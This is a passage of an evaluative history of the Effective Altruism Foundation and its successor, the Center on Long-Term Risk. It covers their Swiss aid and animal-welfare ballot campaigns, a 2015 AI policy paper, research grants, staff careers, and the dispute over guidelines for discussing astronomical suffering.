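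A results framework can show whether a project met its own targets, but not whether the same money would have done more good in another project, which is the question effective altruists usually ask. The rules also favour established Swiss organisations, as the older grants did. A list from Stadt Zürich (2009) includes 70,000 francs for Fastenopfer, a Swiss Catholic charity, to work on uterine prolapse in Nepal, and 30,000 for HEKS, its Protestant counterpart, to work on water and food in Eritrea. The reform probably changed how charities plan and report more than which charities receive money. Confirming this would require comparing the recipients before and after 2019, but the city's guide gives totals without names.

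EAF did little to shape this stage. It had hoped that a few very cost-effective projects, such as the Swiss branch of a group that raises money for malaria nets, would get a share. But by the time of the vote it was concentrating on s-risks and said it could not spend much time on implementation. It also hoped the city would involve Dina Pomeranz, a development economist at the University of Zurich who had backed the counterproposal in the media and sat on EAF's advisory board. The city did not appoint her to its commission for 2022 to 2026.

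### Imitation and later funding

Noémie Zurlinden, an economist who helped run the campaign, told Metzler that she hoped other cities and the federal government would follow Zurich. A later proposal in the canton of Basel-City, also called "1% against global poverty", asked for the same 0.3% to 1% of tax revenue, according to Regierungsrat des Kantons Basel-Stadt's *Kantonale Volksinitiative "1% gegen globale Armut" und Gegenvorschlag* (2024). The canton responded with a counterproposal, as Zurich had, which became law in May 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regierungsrat des Kantons Basel-Stadt's *Umsetzung Gesetz über die internationale Zusammenarbeit* (2025). The matching name and percentages make it very likely that the sponsors copied Zurich, which would count as influence even if EAF had no part in the Basel campaign. However, Geneva already had a similar law when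 EAF started collecting signatures, so EAF did not invent the idea of a fixed share for aid.

EAF's legal entity continued to host policy work after the group had become CLR. In April 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended $15,358 for EAF to research possible policy changes in European development aid. In October it recommended a further $375,000 for research and advocacy on the same subject, which it later followed with $697,268. The three grants total nearly $1.09 million, more than EAF's entire budget for 2020. Open Philanthropy also gave a separate grant of $200,000 for European policy work on biosecurity. None of this money was for AI. The first grant came five months after the Zurich vote, and that success may have helped, but Open Philanthropy does not mention it in its brief grant descriptions.

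### The animal ballots

Sentience Politics, the animal project that left EAF in 2017, used the same method. Its "sustainable nutrition" initiatives were mainly meant to reduce meat consumption, and the environmental benefits were secondary.

| Proposal | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable nutrition (counterproposal) | Zurich | 60% in favour, November 2017 |
| Sustainable nutrition | Basel | 67% against, March 2018 |
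| Sustainable nutrition (counterproposal) | Lucerne | 60% in favour, September 2018 |
| Basic rights for primates | Canton of Basel-City | 74.7% against, 2022 |
| Ban on factory farming | Switzerland | 37% in favour, 2022 |

The Berlin district of Friedrichshain-Kreuzberg adopted a weaker version of the nutrition proposal in about 2018 without a vote. Of the five ballots, the one in Zurich took place in the year that Sentience Politics became independent of EAF, and the other four took place in later years.

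The two successes also achieved less for animals than the percentages suggest. The original texts specified "plant-based" and "animal-friendly" food, but the counterproposals specified only "sustainable" or "environmentally friendly" food, so a canteen could comply by buying local beef. EAF considered the results moderately successful for animals but never measured whether anyone ate less meat. In Zurich's aid vote, by contrast, the compromise kept the clause that EAF wanted most, and the city's accounts show how much the city spent.

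### The 2015 paper on artificial intelligence

Between 2013 and 2019 EAF and its predecessors published seven policy papers. The one on AI, which EAF wrote with the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, appeared in December 2015, when few politicians were discussing the dangers of advanced AI. The summary, Effective Altruism Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends six measures:

1. Promote a factual public debate that concentrates on the most pressing safety questions.
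2. Adapt the law to new technologies and require AI manufacturers to invest more in safety and reliability.
3. Find out whether welfare systems can cope with widespread automation, and examine proposals such as a basic income.
4. Fund research on the risks of AI development and how to prevent them.
5. Encourage international research collaboration, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, partly to avoid an arms race.
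6. Put research on AI systems that might be able to suffer under the supervision of ethics commissions, like those for animal experiments.

The paper opposed a ban on all risky AI research, on the grounds that the work would quickly move to countries with lower safety standards. It supported international collaboration partly to address this problem.

The sixth measure is the most distinctive and an early sign of EAF's later concern with artificial minds. It would also be the hardest to carry out. Commissions on animal experiments can draw on what is known about nerves, pain and behaviour in related species. For AI, the only clue in the summary is that systems built like the human brain are particularly likely to suffer. A commission would need another test for a system that behaves as if it were in pain but is built very differently.

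Metzinger gave these ideas a possible route into European policy. He joined the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published ethics guidelines in 2019, and he sat on EAF's academic advisory board from December 2018 to March 2020. But for years before the 2015 paper, he had warned against creating machines that can suffer, and he would presumably have raised the subject in Brussels without it. Later European rules also require safety and transparency from AI developers, but this is weak evidence of influence because many other people were asking for the same things. A citation in an official document, or testimony from someone who drafted one, would be much stronger evidence.

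## Researchers, successor organisations and outside judgements

From 2018, EAF tried to influence what AI researchers work on through workshops, career coaching and small grants. It had to win researchers over a few at a time, because a ballot could change Zurich's budget but not their choice of research.

### Workshops, coaching and grants

EAF ran three workshops on s-risks from AI in 2019. The first, in Berlin in March, was for junior researchers, and the last, near London in November, mixed junior and more experienced ones. The May workshop near San Francisco was more of a test because its 21 participants already worked on AI safety or strategy at places such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and the logistics 4.5, and estimated that attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done.

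The Effective Altruism Foundation averaged those estimates with a geometric mean, which limits the effect of very high answers. If one guest answers 1 and another 16, the geometric mean is 4, while the ordinary average is 8.5. A factor of four is high for busy people, though guests tend to rate their hosts generously. EAF also reported that its workshops had led several researchers to do more work relevant to s-risks. Their names and later papers would be better evidence than the ratings.

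The coaching figures are harder to interpret. Torges and Vollmer reported more than 80 sessions in 2018 on choosing causes and on careers in s-risk reduction. Their preliminary estimate was that the resulting changes in career plans were worth as much to EAF as at least $400,000 in donations, or about $5,000 a session. EAF did not receive this sum, which would have covered more than 40% of its 2019 budget. Some of the people coached would probably have changed their plans anyway.

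In 2018 EAF also launched the EAF Fund to support outside research. The fund held its first open application round in 2019 and made six grants totalling $221,306, an average of about $37,000. It had another $600,000 that it could not give away, partly because EAF had failed to hire a grantmaking analyst.

The fund still exists under the name of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which lists 46 grants. The latest was £1,200 in March 2026 for research on how advanced AI agents might coordinate without communicating. Some of the funded work is less closely related to s-risks. Recipients named in Giving What We Can's *Center on Long-Term Risk Fund* include Asher Soryl, who studied the ethics of spreading life to other planets, and Nandy Schoots, who spent three months studying why neural networks tend towards simple solutions.

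### Five careers

Caspar Oesterheld's career is probably the best evidence in EAF's favour. He went from FRI to Carnegie Mellon University for doctoral research with Conitzer and helped to run its Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. He was still publishing on surrogate goals in 2026. He might well have become an academic without FRI, but would have been less likely to spend ten years working to make threats between AI systems less harmful.

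EAF can make a similar claim about Jesse Clifton. He was a doctoral student who could already do technical research, and EAF gave him a research topic and a salary. He later served as CLR's executive director until early 2025.

Tobias Baumann, who coined the term "surrogate goals", left to co-found another s-risk organisation in 2020, but in 2026 he and Stefan Torges were two of the three people deciding CLR's grants. EAF probably helped him make a career of working on s-risks, though someone with his priorities might have found a way to do so anyway.

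EAF deserves less credit for Jonas Vollmer's career, since he helped build the organisation. He left in 2020 to run EA Funds, which makes grants for effective altruist donors, and later joined the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

That group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, is the best-known person to have worked for CLR, but EAF deserves little credit for him. He was already researching how soon advanced AI might arrive when CLR hired him in 2020. CLR gave him time to practise detailed forecasting, and while there he wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year forecast published in 2021. He moved to OpenAI in 2022, resigned in 2024 and became widely known only in 2025, as the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. His best-known warnings are about humans losing control of AI rather than about s-risks.

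These five are some of the people who stayed in the field. A fair estimate of EAF's effect on careers would have to track everyone who worked there, including those who left for unrelated work. Some people also stop working on s-risks later. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, its interim research director, Mia Taylor, left in August 2025 for Forethought, another research group, because she expected to do more good working on other longtermist problems.

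In November 2025, four of the Center on Long-Term Risk's five trustees (Vollmer, Torges, Baumann and Max Daniel) had worked for EAF or FRI. The fifth was Linh Chi Nguyen. The continuity within this small group preserved EAF's original purpose, but it also means that CLR's continued interest in s-risks is not an independent endorsement of EAF's priorities.

### Organisations with roots in EAF

Baumann founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with the writer Magnus Vinding. It works on s-risks and on suffering-focused ethics, which EAF had begun to promote less. The centre's work is its founders' own, although EAF trained one of them and left a gap for them to fill.

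The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems and between people and AI. In 2021 the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grantmaker, committed $15 million to it, about 15 times EAF's budget for 2020. CLR advised the grantmaker and concluded in its review of 2021 that this advice had contributed to the growth of the field. If so, even a small share of the credit would matter, given the size of the commitment.

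However, that conclusion comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) itself, and the grantmaker would know better how much difference the advice made. The donors might have funded the subject anyway, since Allan Dafoe and others were already working on it. In a later fundraising appeal, CLR wrote that it had helped to build the field and cited a 2021 paper that its researchers wrote with Dafoe. Two workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper. The paper shows that CLR took part early, but a workshop paper is a modest contribution to a field.

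### A reviewer and a funder

One reviewer, who compared AI safety organisations for donors each year, thought FRI's suffering-focused ethics quite misguided but its approach to them thoughtful. An earlier worry that gifts meant for FRI might pay for EAF's other projects had faded by 2019, because EAF was by then doing little apart from FRI.

The reviewer was less impressed by FRI's output. FRI researchers had led four papers relevant to AI alignment in 2018 and none in 2019, while EAF's spending rose from about $837,000 to $1.125 million. The 2019 count is a little harsh because it leaves out Clifton's agenda, which appeared at the end of the year, and papers that FRI researchers co-wrote but did not lead, such as one on decision theory with the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill. But EAF itself admitted that it had published too little.

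In July 2019 Open Philanthropy granted EAF $1 million over two years. Spread evenly, this would have covered about half of EAF's 2020 budget. Open Philanthropy wrote that it shared the aim of preventing suffering and liked some of EAF's projects without reservation, but had "felt ambivalent about EAF's work to date". It worried that such speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive if EAF did not communicate it carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to emphasise goals that people with different values share.

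Open Philanthropy counted the grant as support for the effective altruism community, not as AI safety research, so the grant is weak evidence that it rated EAF's research highly. Open Philanthropy was paying at least partly for a change of approach, which EAF had already begun.

### Two sets of guidelines

EAF began writing rules for its own side in March 2019. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, worried about readers who combine three beliefs:

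1. The future will probably contain more bad than good.
2. People should do whatever they calculate to be best, even against common sense and the wishes of almost everyone else.
3. People should take ideas seriously enough to act on them in unconventional ways.

Someone who holds all three beliefs might conclude that they should try to cause human extinction, or obstruct those who are trying to prevent it. EAF already discouraged the second belief, and the third is central to effective altruism, so EAF decided to do less to spread the first. It also argued that violence would probably fail or backfire and cause more suffering, and that even a reputation for tolerating violence would shut EAF out of work on AI alignment.

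Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy and one of the two people who investigated the grant, responded with *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019), which made recommendations for organisations that mainly write about preventing extinction. Its endorsers included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Open Philanthropy and the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill.

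| Subject | EAF's advice to suffering-focused writers | Beckstead's advice to other longtermists |
|---|---|---|
| Bad futures | Discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks, not how bad the future could be overall | Acknowledge that the future could contain great suffering even if humanity survives |
| Disputed ethics | Include some of the best arguments against your view and, where appropriate, mention how widely effective altruists accept them | State the assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject |
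| Reading | Consider citing works by critics, including Beckstead's thesis | Get to know four works on s-risks and related ethics |
| Conflict with honesty | Choose honesty | Choose the truth |

A reader of EAF's plans for 2020 complained that this exchange was lopsided. The reader argued that writers who think happiness matters just as much give up nothing by mentioning astronomical suffering, since almost everyone already agrees it would be terrible, while suffering-focused writers had to weaken the case for their own ethics. The reader accepted that the arrangement might help research on s-risks but thought it a loss for anyone who wanted to promote suffering-focused ethics, and suggested that two separate organisations might be best.

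Vollmer replied that both texts recommend much the same thing, which is to mention moral uncertainty and the other side's important arguments while stating one's own views honestly. He thought balanced writing would also persuade more people in effective altruism. He added that most of the feedback had been positive and that EAF would review the guidelines after a year and drop them if necessary.

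The texts partly support the reader's view. Beckstead asked writers to admit that they were assuming, for example, that future lives will be good on average. But he did not ask them to present the best arguments for suffering-focused ethics. He recommended works on s-risks as background reading, while EAF suggested that its side cite its critics. The advice that mattered most to EAF was on discussing ways to limit astronomical harms, and Beckstead asked writers to follow it only if they felt comfortable doing so, thought it plausibly helpful and had a receptive audience.

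In return, EAF gained access. Torges wrote in a July 2019 message, later published by its recipient, that EAF had been able to comment on important 80,000 Hours material and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk, and that Beckstead had invited several people to the May workshop. Far more people read those works than read FRI's papers, so commenting on them may have been EAF's best chance to influence what other longtermists thought about. Earlier drafts would show how much EAF's comments changed the texts.

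### Knutsson's allegations

That message went to Simon Knutsson, a former FRI researcher who was by then a doctoral student in philosophy in Stockholm. He objected to the guidelines and asked EAF to remove him from FRI's website. That October he published a long critical essay, much of it about other people and organisations.

Knutsson (2019) alleged that EAF and Beckstead had used private guidelines, funding and personal contacts to discourage pessimistic views about ethics and the future. He gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without EAF's guidelines. He also wrote that EAF had told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. The official reason was to prevent violence, but Knutsson suspected that those involved also wanted to protect their own ethical views from competition.

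Knutsson gave examples of what he considered pressure. A journal had accepted his paper *The World Destruction Argument*, which challenges the common objection that the view that only reducing suffering matters would justify destroying the world. Knutsson answered that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it could justify killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings. Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract, and dropped the matter when Knutsson refused. Vollmer told Knutsson that he himself might have discouraged someone from posting about the argument online if the post had used the phrase "world destruction". Knutsson added that he did not think anyone at EAF had malicious intentions.

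In November 2019 Knutsson asked Torges whether Open Philanthropy had made the guidelines a condition of the grant. According to Knutsson (2019), Torges replied first that he could not share more information and then that EAF did not want to engage with him on the issue. Open Philanthropy told Knutsson it had nothing to add to its public explanation. EAF published both sets of guidelines that December and conceded that it should have done so sooner and sought feedback more systematically.

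Other effective altruists were mostly unsympathetic. In an online discussion of Knutsson's essay *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, Peter Hurford wrote that it seemed very reasonable to discourage people from trying to end the world. He also criticised Knutsson for making almost no effort to check his claims or give the accused a chance to reply. Knutsson explained that he had too little time and feared for his safety. The criticism is weaker in EAF's case, because Knutsson had raised his objections with its managers in July and sent them questions after publication.

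Some of what he alleged is undisputed. Beckstead worked on both the grant and the guidelines, Open Philanthropy wanted the grant to change how EAF and others approached longtermism, and EAF publicly listed the grant among the benefits it expected from the guidelines. It is therefore fair to say that the grant and the guidelines were linked. No one has proved that the guidelines were a formal condition of the grant, or that anyone wanted to suppress a rival philosophy. A funder can reasonably ask a group that discusses the end of humanity to write carefully. Applying the guidelines to scholarly papers is harder to justify, because university researchers need to be free to defend unpopular conclusions.

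### Judgements since 2025

Recent outside judgements are mostly grants. In 2025 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of AI safety, gave CLR $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)*. This was well under a tenth of CLR's income the previous year. The grant shows that a donor outside EAF's old circle thought the work worth funding, but not how good he thought it was.

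When Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, he wrote that he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of efforts to reduce s-risks, meaning that nobody can tell whether these efforts will reduce or increase suffering overall. Surrogate goals, for example, could do more harm than good if they made extortion much more common.

Almost any attempt to shape the distant future could backfire, so Clifton's doubt applies to much more than EAF. But it is a serious problem for EAF, whose main achievement was getting more people to work on s-risks. CLR continued without him, and by the summer of 2025 its researchers were running experiments on how language models develop undesirable personas.
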